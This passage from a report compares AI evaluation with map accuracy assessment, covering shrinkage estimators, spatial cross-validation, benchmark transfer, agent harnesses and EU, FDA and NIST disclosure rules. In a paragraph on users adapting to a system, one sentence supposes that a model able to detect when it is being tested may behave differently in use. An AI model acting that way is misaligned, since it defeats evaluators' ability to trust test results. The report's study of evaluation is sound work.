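When the predictions were weak, the untuned estimator did worse than using no predictions. Tuning prevented this but added little accuracy. In the last two rows, the estimate for each task type draws more on task types from the same benchmark than on the rest, and this version had the lowest error with every kind of prediction. With predictions based on difficulty, its error was 5.9 points, close to the 5.6 points obtained from labels alone with twice as many questions.

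Most of the improvement came from having a good prediction for each task type. Pulling the scores for each type toward a common average, without using predictions, lowered the error only from 8.2 to 8.0. The two single models were almost equally good at predicting individual answers, but the general model's average score on each type was a much better guide to phi-4's. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and poorly on following instructions, so its averages were misleading.

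Few developers will have predictions as good as the difficulty scores, which require thousands of earlier models' answers to the same questions. Those answers exist for a public benchmark but not for a customer's private documents.

### Results for chatbot conversations

Kawano and colleagues also treated the rated conversations in PRISM as traffic to a deployed service and estimated the average rating for each of the 63 combinations of model and conversation type. A properly drawn 10% sample gave about 108 ratings per group. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted every rating for about six dollars in total. Its predictions correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with the group averages, so they are more useful for smoothing than for correcting single groups.

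Some versions also used each response's length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the participant chose it over the alternatives. Errors below are in points on the 1-to-100 rating scale.

| Estimator | Information used | Typical error | Coverage | Error estimated from one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | none | 2.51 | 95.0% | 2.90 |
| Tuned | judge | 2.42 | 95.0% | 2.75 |
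| Tuned | judge and response facts | 2.15 | 94.9% | 2.39 |
| Fay–Herriot on tuned estimates | judge | 2.25 | 94.5% | 2.43 |
| Fay–Herriot on tuned estimates | judge and response facts | 1.53 | 94.3% | 1.09 |
| The same, with groups by model | judge | 1.94 | 96.4% | 2.07 |
| The same, with groups by model | judge and response facts | 1.72 | 96.4% | 1.72 |

The best version cut the error by 39% compared with labels alone. Part of that gain may not carry over to other services. Participants rated the responses they chose far higher than the others, but most deployed assistants give one answer at a time and so have no record of such choices. Without the response facts, the best reduction was 22%.

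Grouping by model improved the estimates when the judge was the only source of information but made them worse once the response facts were included. No version is best in every case, so a tester needs a way to choose between them without knowing the true values.

### When the weak condition is real

Shrinkage assumes that an unusual result is probably due to chance, which is sometimes wrong. The model estimates that the assistant is right on 87% of leases, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 96%. If the true figure is 75%, the interval excludes it. Shrinkage is strongest where there are the fewest labels. In the PRISM sample that Kawano and colleagues examined in detail, smoothing roughly halved the width of the intervals in the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates. Those groups also had the lowest satisfaction, so an overconfident interval would do the most harm there.

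A good prediction for each condition reduces this danger. If the judge's low scores on leases led the regression to predict 77% instead of 90%, the same weights would give an estimate of about 77%. But if the judge missed the assistant's mistakes on leases, its scores would not reduce the danger.

Kawano and colleagues' answer is to test the smoothing itself, with a form of cross-validation:

1. Divide the labelled cases in each condition at random into five parts.
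2. Calculate each candidate estimate from four of the parts, and compare it with the plain average of the labels in the fifth.
3. Repeat this with each part held out in turn, and average the squared differences.
4. Subtract the portion of those differences that comes from noise in the held-out labels, and adjust for the fact that all five parts come from the same sample and share its luck.

The last column of the PRISM table shows the result for one sample. The method ranked all seven candidates correctly but estimated the best one's error at 1.09, when the typical value was 1.53. Over 100 samples, its reported error for the chosen estimator averaged 1.07 times the true error. Without step 4, the choice of estimator was just as good, but the reported error was four times too high. Splitting the labels into two independent halves, one for fitting and one for checking, overstated the error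 by a factor of 2.6.

This is a good reply to the objection that nobody can tell whether a model smooths too much overall, but the score is an average over conditions, so it doesn't show how smoothing affects any single one. Suppose smoothing added a 20-point error to one of the 34 task types. The overall error of the best method would rise from 5.9 to about 6.9 points, still well below the 8.2 for labels alone, so smoothing would still perform better in the validation. For the traffic data, Kawano and colleagues weight each group by its share of responses, which makes errors in small groups count even less.

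Average coverage has the same limitation. It can be 94% even if the intervals for two of the 34 types never contain the true value, as long as the intervals for the other 32 always do.

Dong and Li (2026) developed the earlier version of this validation in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*. Their target is also a weighted average of errors across areas, and they applied the method to female literacy in the provinces and districts of Zambia. They warn that estimates can look good at a coarser level, such as the whole country, and still be badly biased for smaller areas, especially when the model smooths too much.

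A developer who uses shrinkage should therefore publish the plain result and the number of labels beside each smoothed estimate, so readers can see that the 87% for leases began as 15 out of 20. Where the plain and smoothed results differ widely, or where a failure would be serious, people should label more cases. If they checked 100 new leases and found 75 right, the margin would be ±8.5 points, which rules out the 90% average. This would be a single comparison, with no need to correct for the other 19, because the tester would have chosen leases before drawing the new pages.

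## When does a test result hold in another setting?

Testing the assistant on 100 new leases shows how well it reads similar leases. A customer whose leases come from another country, or who buys the software after its next update, needs to know whether the result still applies. Map makers have argued about this problem for years because they often train a model on measurements from a few places and then use it to map a continent.

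### Testing a model and assessing a map

A map producer can train a model on part of the training data and test it on the rest. According to Tyukavina and colleagues, this test helps the producer choose between models and settings, but measuring the accuracy of the finished map requires a separate probability sample.

The two results can differ because training data usually come from wherever someone happened to collect them, so a test on part of those data measures accuracy in those places. Even if the training data are a probability sample, Tyukavina and colleagues advise against relying on the part set aside for testing, because its labels probably contain the same mistakes as the map, which inflates the accuracy estimate.

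Both approaches are in use today. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026), a guide to making maps from Earth observation (EO) data, follows two examples. The makers of WorldCereal, a global crop map, check its cropland layer with a probability sample. The makers of ECHOSAT, a map of canopy height, use their own test set. The guide also describes a common fault in such test sets. Some producers split their data by satellite image tile, but neighbouring tiles overlap, so the same patch of ground can be in both the training and the test data.

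Users who follow the CEOS protocol's advice to check a global map for their own region may find few sample points there. Suppose an assessor checks 1,500 random points across the world's land. A country with 1% of the land would contain about 15 of them, and if the map were 90% accurate there, the estimate of its accuracy would have a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend keeping the points that fall in the region and adding more until the estimate is precise enough. To reduce the margin to ±5 percentage points, this country would need about 123 more sample points.

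### The dispute over spatial hold-outs

Many map makers can't collect a probability sample, so they rely on cross-validation. They split their data into parts called folds, usually at random. For each fold, they train a model on the other folds and test it on that one.

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) shows how misleading it can be to test a model on randomly held-out data. The researchers combined measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 squares, each a kilometre wide. They trained a model to predict each square's forest biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain. In cross-validation with random folds, the model appeared to explain 53% of the variation in biomass. When the researchers grouped the squares into 44 geographical clusters and held out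 a whole cluster at a time, the share explained fell to 14% and the typical error rose from 19% to 26%. Predicting the same average biomass everywhere would have given an error of 28%.

Forests near each other have similar biomass, and in these data the similarity extended to about 120 km. With random folds, almost every test square had training squares close by. A model that used only geographical coordinates did about as well as the full model, and the full model's predictors could locate a square to within about 25 km. The full model had apparently learned where each square was, rather than how satellite readings relate to biomass. It explained almost none of the variation in biomass in squares more than 100 km from the nearest training data.

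Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 training points, trained a model and estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three arrangements of the training points. A separate probability sample gave the correct error on average in all three arrangements. Random folds gave nearly the correct error when the training points covered the whole area, but underestimated it when the points were clustered. Spatial hold-outs overestimated the error in all three arrangements.

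They explain that most pixels in a well-sampled area have a training point nearby. Requiring every test point to be far from the training data therefore makes the test harder than the mapping task. A probability sample needs no distance rule, because its points fall close to training data about as often as the map's pixels do.

Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, argues that the two sides measure different things. A map's accuracy is a fixed quantity for a stated set of places, while a model's performance also includes how well it works in places without training data. On this view, the result from central Africa is a fair warning about forests far from any measurements, but a poor estimate of accuracy for a map that also covers well-sampled forests. Wadoux and colleagues are right about map accuracy but go too far in concluding that spatial methods "have no theoretical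 underpinning", since someone who wants to use a model in a new country has good reason to test it by holding out whole countries.

In both experiments, random folds gave overly optimistic results when the data were clustered, as most ecological data are. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, recommend making the test as hard as the actual prediction task. One method is to measure how far each pixel on the map is from its nearest training point, then choose folds so that the held-out points are at similar distances from the remaining training points.

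Suppose four pixels are 10, 40, 80 and 150 km from the nearest training point. Random folds might put the held-out points at 2, 3, 5 and 10 km, which differ from the pixels' distances by 65 km on average. Another way of grouping the points might give 12, 35, 70 and 120 km, an average difference of about 12 km. The method would choose the second grouping.

Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon experiment with two more arrangements of training points. Matched folds gave reliable estimates except when the model had to predict an entirely new region. In that case, even matched folds were too optimistic, because rearranging the data can't reproduce conditions missing from it.

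Matching the folds can also change which model a developer prefers. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, mapped the number of plant species across South America from clustered field surveys. Their model explained 71% of the variation with random folds and 47% with matched folds. Dropping six of its eleven predictors raised the matched-fold figure to 52% but left the random-fold figure at 71%, so a developer using random folds would have seen no improvement from the simpler model. Part of the five-point gain could be luck, because the researchers chose the predictors and measured the gain on the same folds.

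AI developers face the same choice whenever their test cases fall into related groups. If the developer of the document-reading assistant holds out random pages, many of them will be by people whose other letters are in the training data. That is a fair test for a firm that hears from the same clients every month, but it is too easy for an archive that is about to scan letters by new writers. For the archive, the developer should choose some writers and hold out all their letters. If half the archive's new pages will be by writers in the training data, half the test pages should be too.

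### The area of applicability

No test covers every condition, so users also need to know where a test's result stops applying. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) proposed a way to map that boundary. The "area of applicability" is the area where a model's average error should be about the same as in cross-validation. The calculation has five steps.

1. Put every predictor, such as rainfall or elevation, on a common scale by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
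2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model, so that differences the model barely uses count for little.
3. For each pixel k, find the distance d_k to the most similar training point. The distance between k and a training point i is √Σ w_j²(x_kj − x_ij)², where x_kj is the scaled value of predictor j at pixel k and w_j is that predictor's importance.
4. Divide by the average distance between training points, d̄, to get the dissimilarity index, DI_k = d_k / d̄.
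5. Calculate the same index for every training point, comparing it only with training points in other folds. Use these values to set a limit, and exclude every pixel whose index is above it.

In Meyer and Pebesma's illustration, a new location is at a distance of 2.46 from the most similar training point, and the average distance between training points is 2.29. The index is the ratio of the two, 1.07, so the location differs more from its closest match in the training data than training points differ from each other on average. If the limit were 0.6, the location would be outside the area of applicability.

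Meyer and Pebesma tried six options for the limit on 972 simulated mapping tasks and chose the 95th percentile of the training points' values. With this limit, the error inside the area closely matched the cross-validation error, and the error outside was considerably higher. They chose the limit because it produced this match, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. The published version of *Predicting into unknown space?* instead uses the highest value after removing outliers. Simulations by Linnenbrink and colleagues provide separate support, because their cross-validation estimates matched the true error better when pixels outside the area were excluded.

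The choice of folds affects both the accuracy figure and the area it applies to. Random folds keep each held-out point close to the training data, which gives a low limit and therefore high accuracy over a small area. Spatial folds give lower accuracy over a larger area. Quoting the accuracy from random folds for the larger area would be a mistake.

The index only measures differences in the predictors, so two forests with the same climate and the same appearance from space would count as similar even if loggers had thinned one of them. A single unusual training point can bring a large region inside the boundary, so Meyer and colleagues suggest also reporting how many training points are similar to each pixel. A model's prediction intervals cannot replace the index. Meyer and Pebesma show that the intervals of a random forest, the type of model used in all these studies, stay the same width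 beyond the range of the training data, where its predictions are least reliable.

A developer could calculate a similar index for an AI system by embedding the pages and measuring how far a customer's page is from the nearest test page. This would reveal obvious gaps, such as a script that no test page contained. But the method relies on similar cases being about equally difficult, and in *Humanity's First Exam* models often failed just one of four close variants of a question. A short distance is therefore much weaker evidence that a test result will hold for a language model than for a biomass map.

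### From a benchmark to a law firm

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a simpler check for AI, which is to describe the test and the intended use in the same five fields and look for differences. Its main example is a law firm that wants to do research with a model that scored high on a legal reasoning benchmark.

| Field | Benchmark | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model | The model plus a legal database, prompts, a citation checker and review by a lawyer |
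| Population | Questions written to the benchmark's rules | Two kinds of research request in Ontario employment law |
| Conditions | The question comes with the relevant materials | The system has to search for them |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect in the finished memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns describe "legal tasks", but none of the fields match. Each difference needs evidence that it doesn't matter, or a new test.

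Reynolds then works through a new test with invented results. The firm tries the whole system on 200 past requests of each kind and will accept defects in no more than 3% of finished memos. Of the 200 memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable, 38 have defects as drafts and one still does after review. The upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the firm can use the system for these requests. Of the 200 memos on how much notice a dismissed employee is owed, 52 have defects as drafts and 18 (9%) still do after review, so the firm can't use the system for these requests. The firm also repeats the test with irrelevant cases near the top of the search results. Two of the termination-clause memos then have defects after review and the upper bound is 3.11%, so the firm can't yet tell whether the defect rate is within its limit under this condition.

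These conclusions don't depend on the benchmark score. The firm tested only one system, which has one score, so the score can't explain why one kind of request went well and the other badly. To show that the benchmark predicts defects, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests. The firm's own test replaces the benchmark, much as a new regional assessment replaces a global one.

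Some vendors have skipped this step and inferred how a product would perform from a property of one component. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues of legal research tools whose makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations, or made-up content, on the grounds that the tools draw on trusted databases. The study found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

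Combining two results can also give a wrong prediction even when they match in every field. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos. The first produces 20 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations, and reviewers catch 19. The second has a higher benchmark score and produces 10, but most of these leave out an important case, which is harder to notice, and reviewers catch 6. Overall, reviewers catch 25 of the 30 defective drafts, or 83%. Applying that rate to both systems would predict that reviewers miss about three from the first and two from the second, but they actually miss one and four.

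### An agent's score depends on its software

Agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, make it especially hard to tell what a test measured. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, manages its memory and carries out its tool requests. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes many ways the harness and the rest of the test setup can change a score.

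One harness may repair a badly formatted tool request that another rejects. On a long task, the harness has to shorten the record of earlier steps and may drop information needed later. A provider's content filter can block a request before it reaches the model, and a test that records only final answers would count this as the model's failure. The same model can also give different outputs depending on the program that runs it. In a task with many steps, a small early difference can change everything that follows. Tests that use the live web also change as pages and search results change, so some researchers have replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents.

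Suppose two models score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same harness, the result supports the claim that the first is better in that harness. If each developer built its own harness, the result compares two complete products and doesn't show which model is better. Neither test shows whether the lead would hold with different tools. To find that out, evaluators would need to run both models under several conditions and report the range of scores.

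This is close to the distinction between testing a classifier and assessing a map. A developer choosing a model for an existing product needs to compare models in the same harness, while a customer needs to see the product tested with the tools it will have. Zhu and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure any of these effects, so their paper doesn't establish how many points a harness usually changes a score by.

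A benchmark's software also changes over time. Zhu and colleagues recommend running some systems under both the old and new versions. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same, readers can compare results across the two versions. Otherwise, they should treat the versions as separate tests.

### Gains and losses that cancel

An update can change a system's accuracy in some conditions without changing its average. For example, an update to the document-reading assistant might lower its accuracy on clean scans from 95% to 92% and raise it on handwriting from 50% to 71%. In the developer's test mix, the change on clean scans lowers overall accuracy by 0.70 × 3 = 2.1 points and the change on handwriting raises it by 0.10 × 21 = 2.1 points, so overall accuracy stays at 87.5%. A developer who compared only the averages might conclude that nothing had changed,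 but a firm that scans only clean invoices would get 60% more errors, because its error rate would rise from 5% to 8%.

Reporting by condition would reveal this change, but gains and losses can also cancel within a condition. Reynolds imagines 100 questions, each scored from 0 to 1, where 50 scores rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20. The net change is zero, although every score has changed. To detect this, a tester needs the score for each question and the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, which here is 0.20.

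Reynolds also gives figures from a real dataset, in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median net change in score was 0.7 points in either direction, while the median of the average change per question was 6.8 points. Some of this change could be random, because a model with an even chance of answering a question correctly will get different results on two attempts half the time. A tester should therefore also repeat the original questions to measure how much the results vary without the added text.

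A system can also be stable and still perform badly. If it fails ten of the questions 80% of the time both before and after an update, every measure of change for those questions will be zero.

### Where the comparison with maps breaks down

A map's strata have fixed boundaries and known sizes, and an assessor can list every pixel. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is a log of past requests. If a developer draws a probability sample from September's log, it can estimate September's accuracy with the same guarantees that a map assessor has. Applying that estimate to October is a forecast, and design-based inference provides no margin of error for it.

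A map of forests in 2020 describes 2020, so an assessor can still check it years later, even if the forests have since changed. A customer buying an AI system, however, cares mostly about how it will handle future requests, and the system may change while its name stays the same. Reynolds suggests testing on cases from a later period than those used in development, and testing again after any major change to the model or its database. Testing on later cases at least shows whether accuracy has already begun to drift.

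Distance is also harder to measure for AI. Map makers can use kilometres to decide whether a test point is too close to the training data, but AI developers have to decide what makes two documents or tasks similar. A reasonable substitute is to reserve all the data from some writers, clients or question templates for testing, but this works only for the kinds of similarity that the developer has thought of.

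People may also change how they use an AI system in response to its performance. If a firm notices that the assistant misreads handwriting and gives those pages to a colleague, the assistant's overall accuracy rises from 87.5% to 91.7% without any improvement in the software. If customers instead trust the assistant more and send it twice as much handwriting, its accuracy falls to about 84%. Maps can also affect the land they describe, for example if loggers avoid areas that inspectors are watching, but labelling a pixel doesn't change it. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also behave differently in use.

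Within a single task, each action an agent takes affects what it sees next, so two agents that start with the same task can soon face different situations, and nobody can list those situations in advance. A tester can still draw a probability sample of starting tasks and count each complete run as one case. The result then applies to the agent and harness tested. A new version of either may change the path the agent takes through the same tasks.

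## What must map makers and AI developers disclose now?

Customers can't judge whether a test result applies to them unless the developer tells them which system it tested, on which cases and under what conditions. Map makers have detailed norms for this kind of disclosure, which depend on journals and professional pressure rather than law. The European Union legally requires some disclosure from AI developers, but the main rules don't take effect until December 2027. Guidance in the United States is not binding.

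### Four stages of map validation

CEOS grades the evidence behind satellite products in four stages. Tyukavina and colleagues explain what each stage means for a land cover map.

| Stage | Reference sample | Publication and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May be small, need not be a probability sample, and may cover only part of the mapped period | No peer review needed |
| 2 | Probability sample, typically of more than 30 locations, covering the whole period | Peer-reviewed, but with some flaws in the method or its description |
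| 3 | As in stage 2 | Peer-reviewed, in line with good practice, with standard errors or confidence intervals for overall and per-class accuracy |
| 4 | As in stage 3, updated for each new version or year | As in stage 3, updated each time |

Producers should aim for stage 3 with every new global map, and for stage 4 if they update their maps. They don't have to go through the stages in order. Stage 4 is still uncommon, mainly because few projects budget for repeated checks.

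Thirty locations is a very low minimum. A sample of that size would give a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points at 90% accuracy, and it would probably include no locations from a class covering 2% of the area. The intervals required at stage 3 would at least show readers how little can be concluded from the sample.

The stages grade the accuracy assessment, so a poor map can reach stage 3 if its producer measures the errors properly. The European Space Agency's WorldCover is at stage 4, yet in Kerner and colleagues' comparison it mapped only 34% of Kenya's cropland as cropland. Most AI benchmark scores would probably be at stage 1, because the questions are not a probability sample of any real use.

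### What an accuracy report should contain

Tyukavina and colleagues ask map producers to publish:

- the confusion matrix, in shares of the mapped area instead of counts of sampled points
- user's and producer's accuracy for each class, alongside overall accuracy
- a standard error or confidence interval for every estimate
- the sampling method, the labelling rules and the formulas
- the reference label for each sampled location, with the evidence behind it
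- any departure from the plan, such as sites that nobody could visit.

They also encourage producers to estimate the area of each class from the same sample. This takes little extra work, but producers often leave it out.

The rule about area shares matters most for rare classes. In Olofsson and colleagues' forest-change example, raw counts gave a producer's accuracy of 96% for deforestation, but weighting by area reduced it to 75%.

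Publishing the individual labels lets outsiders check them. Tyukavina and colleagues encourage users who find poor labels to tell the producer or the editors of the journal that published the map. If privacy or licensing rules prevent full publication, the producer can release the labels without coordinates, or with image previews that don't reveal the location. Similarly, an AI developer with confidential test documents could publish each document's type, language and scan quality, and whether the system read it correctly. Outsiders could then regroup the results, but they couldn't check the reference answers.

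The protocol also recommends spending at least 30% of a mapping project's total budget on accuracy assessment. It cites 2006 guidance by Strahler and colleagues, which suggested at least a third of the cost and effort. Producers should set this money aside before they start making the map, and keep it separate from the budget for training data.

A fixed percentage is only a rule of thumb, because the number of sample points depends on the precision required, not the cost of making the map. Suppose a project spends $700,000 on production and $300,000 on assessment. If better software cuts the production cost to $100,000, the same assessment would take 75% of the budget. A producer who kept to 30% would have only about $43,000 for it. For the largest AI models, 30% of the training cost would pay for far more testing than most claims need. The more useful lesson for AI developers is to decide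 on the test and its budget before they have a product to defend.

### How well map makers comply

Tyukavina and colleagues reviewed the published evidence for 12 global land cover maps with pixels of 500 metres or finer. The table shows how often they reached each verdict.

| Question | Yes | Partly or unclear | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone validated the map? | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Did the producer describe the method well? | 8 | 2 | 2 |
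| Are the reference data public? | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Has the producer updated the validation? | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Makers of these maps now normally test them, but they don't normally publish the evidence. For FROM-GLC10, the reviewers found only an overall accuracy figure and couldn't tell which reference data its makers had used. For Esri's map, which showed no cropland at any of the reference points in Mali, they found no adequate account of how the makers drew or labelled the sample. The last row of the table is less serious than it looks, because three of the nine maps without an update cover only a single year.

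The reviewers placed two maps at stage 4, five at stage 3, three at stage 2, and two on the border between stages 2 and 3. Some of these grades seem generous. One stage 3 map, GLC-FCS30, relied on a compilation of existing datasets that was not a probability sample, although the protocol's description of stage 3 requires one. Neither of the stage 4 maps had public reference data. Several of the protocol's authors also helped make or validate maps on the list, including two from the University of Maryland, so they were partly reviewing their own work. The reviewers gave reasons for each verdict, so readers can check it.

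Other global maps have weaker evidence. Tyukavina and colleagues complain that producers still release many without a rigorous, independent assessment. As a result, users mistake errors for real change. Suppose two annual forest maps are each 95% accurate, with independent errors, and no forest has changed. The maps would still disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of the area. Anyone who subtracted one map from the other would count that area as changed, which is why the protocol asks producers to validate change as a separate class.

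No single body enforces these norms. Good journal reviewers will generally expect at least stage 2, and CEOS keeps a public list of maps and can leave out those with flawed or poorly described assessments. Volunteer experts maintain the guidance.

Map makers also have some numerical targets. The Global Climate Observing System, an international programme that sets requirements for climate data, limits the error for each land cover class to 25% or 35%, depending on the type of map, and has a goal of 5%. Most classes in current high-resolution global maps are within the limit, but only permanent snow and ice meets the goal. The programme can set these targets because climate researchers use the maps for broadly similar purposes, whereas the uses covered by a law on all high-risk AI have no such common purpose.

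### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that some systems are high-risk because they have a listed use in an area such as education, law enforcement or public services. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment before sale, such as MRI scanners. The Act directly requires accuracy only for high-risk systems.

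The European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 15* and *Annex IV* pages contain the main provisions on accuracy. A "provider" is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses it.

| Provision | Key wording | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1) | "an appropriate level of accuracy" | A requirement for the system itself |
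| Article 15(3) | "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" | Instructions for deployers |
| Article 13(3)(b)(ii) | "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact on" expected accuracy | Instructions for deployers |
| Article 13(3)(b)(v) | "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" | Instructions for deployers |
| Annex IV(3) | "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" | Technical file for authorities |
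| Annex IV(4) | "the appropriateness of the performance metrics" | Technical file for authorities |

The "circumstances" in Article 13 are very close to operating conditions. Providers must name these circumstances, but the article does not expressly require an accuracy figure for each. If the document-reading assistant were part of a high-risk system, its developer could declare an accuracy of 87.5% and add that handwriting may reduce it, without telling deployers that accuracy on handwriting is only 50%. A regulator could reply that Article 13 also requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and that a warning without the figure is not complete. That seems the better reading, but no court has ruled on it.

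The "and" in "known and foreseeable" could also cause problems. Read literally, the phrase covers only circumstances the provider already knows about, so a provider that never tested handwriting would have nothing to declare. The next clause, on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, says "known or foreseeable". The drafters may not have intended a difference, but a provider that wanted to disclose little could rely on it.

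The provisions on groups apply to people, so they would cover performance by age or sex but not by scan quality or document length. Article 13 does not expressly require a confidence interval, the number of test cases or an account of how the provider chose them. The instructions must include information about the test data only "when appropriate". The technical file must contain more, including the main characteristics of the test data and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Regulators can therefore see evidence that a customer may never receive.

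Providers must justify their choice of metrics, which could expose a misleading headline figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, an app that never reported it could score about as high, so the provider would struggle to justify using overall accuracy in the technical file.

In its request for technical standards, the Commission defined "accuracy" in the Act as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. Providers can therefore choose measures other than overall accuracy, such as user's and producer's accuracy, if they suit the task better. The Act sets no minimum score.

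### When the EU rules take effect

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and also simplified documentation duties for smaller companies.

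Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and makes only minor changes could therefore sell it for years without declaring its accuracy. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The delay is partly due to missing standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

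One of those unfinished standards covers accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select and measure metrics and what to document, but to let providers choose an acceptable level, which they worry will make compliance superficial. The CEOS protocol also sets no minimum accuracy, but it is still demanding because a producer who follows it can't hide a class's low accuracy behind an overall figure. An AI standard could do much the same by requiring a probability sample wherever possible, a result for each declared circumstance, and an interval for each result.

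General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for them and instead referred developers to a code of practice. A company that builds a high-risk product on such a model would be subject to the accuracy duties. It would have to declare the accuracy of the whole product and could not rely only on a benchmark score for the underlying model.

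### Guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, so manufacturers take its guidance seriously even though it isn't binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency regulates only some health care AI as medical devices. It generally doesn't regulate software that only handles a hospital's billing, for example.

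In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI-enabled devices should submit before a device goes on sale and how they should manage it afterwards. According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidance encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor devices in use for problems such as drift, a gradual change in performance.

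The word "representative" can be vague in such guidance. CEOS's formal definition of its higher validation stages still includes a "globally representative" set of locations. Tyukavina and colleagues point out that the term has no standard meaning, so their protocol relies on probability sampling. A manufacturer could likewise call its patients representative because their average age matches the country's, even if every scan came from one hospital's machines. A statement of how it selected the patients and hospitals would be easier to check.

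The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its second-tier list of priorities for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards, and it plans to write draft guidance on them during the fiscal year.

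The FDA has already finished its guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In such a plan, a manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make to a device's AI and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Article 13 of the EU's Act similarly requires the instructions to describe changes that the provider planned at the time of the original assessment. Both rules address the problem behind CEOS stage 4, that an old test result may not apply to a new version.

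In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI. In it, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of actual use, and to document how far results generalise beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. This is closer to reporting by operating condition than the EU's wording on groups of people, but NIST doesn't specify a sample size, an interval or a format.

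### From model cards to Evaluation Cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji from the face-analysis studies, had already proposed a format called the model card, a short document that accompanies a released model. It states the model's intended uses and gives separate results for relevant groups and conditions, including combinations such as age and skin type. The original proposal also asked for confidence intervals where possible. "Model card" is now a common name for AI documentation, but a document with that name need not include these separate results.

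In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) offer a newer reporting template and audit current practice. They started with 748 papers, kept the 52 that proposed ways to evaluate AI or report the results, and extracted 730 recommendations. They checked the coding with kappa, a use that Foody still accepts. The resulting framework covers how an evaluation is designed, prepared, run, published and maintained.

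The template traces every score through up to five levels. For example, a reader might see that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", a name that covers several related tests. The card shows that this score is the model's accuracy on the advanced mathematics questions in MATH-500, a benchmark in a collection by the company Artificial Analysis. Without those details, readers could easily compare the score with one from a different set of questions.

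Results by condition would appear at the fourth level, which Reuel and colleagues call the "split". Typical splits are algebra within a mathematics test or Python within a programming test. However, a split for poor scans can exist only if someone has labelled the test cases by scan quality. A card can also leave many of the template's fields empty and still be valid. Reuel and colleagues chose this because developers have seldom adopted forms they must fill in by hand. Their system instead collects most of the information automatically from existing databases and documents.

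They applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.
- Where both a developer and an outside organisation had reported a result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.
- For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields contained any information.
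- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

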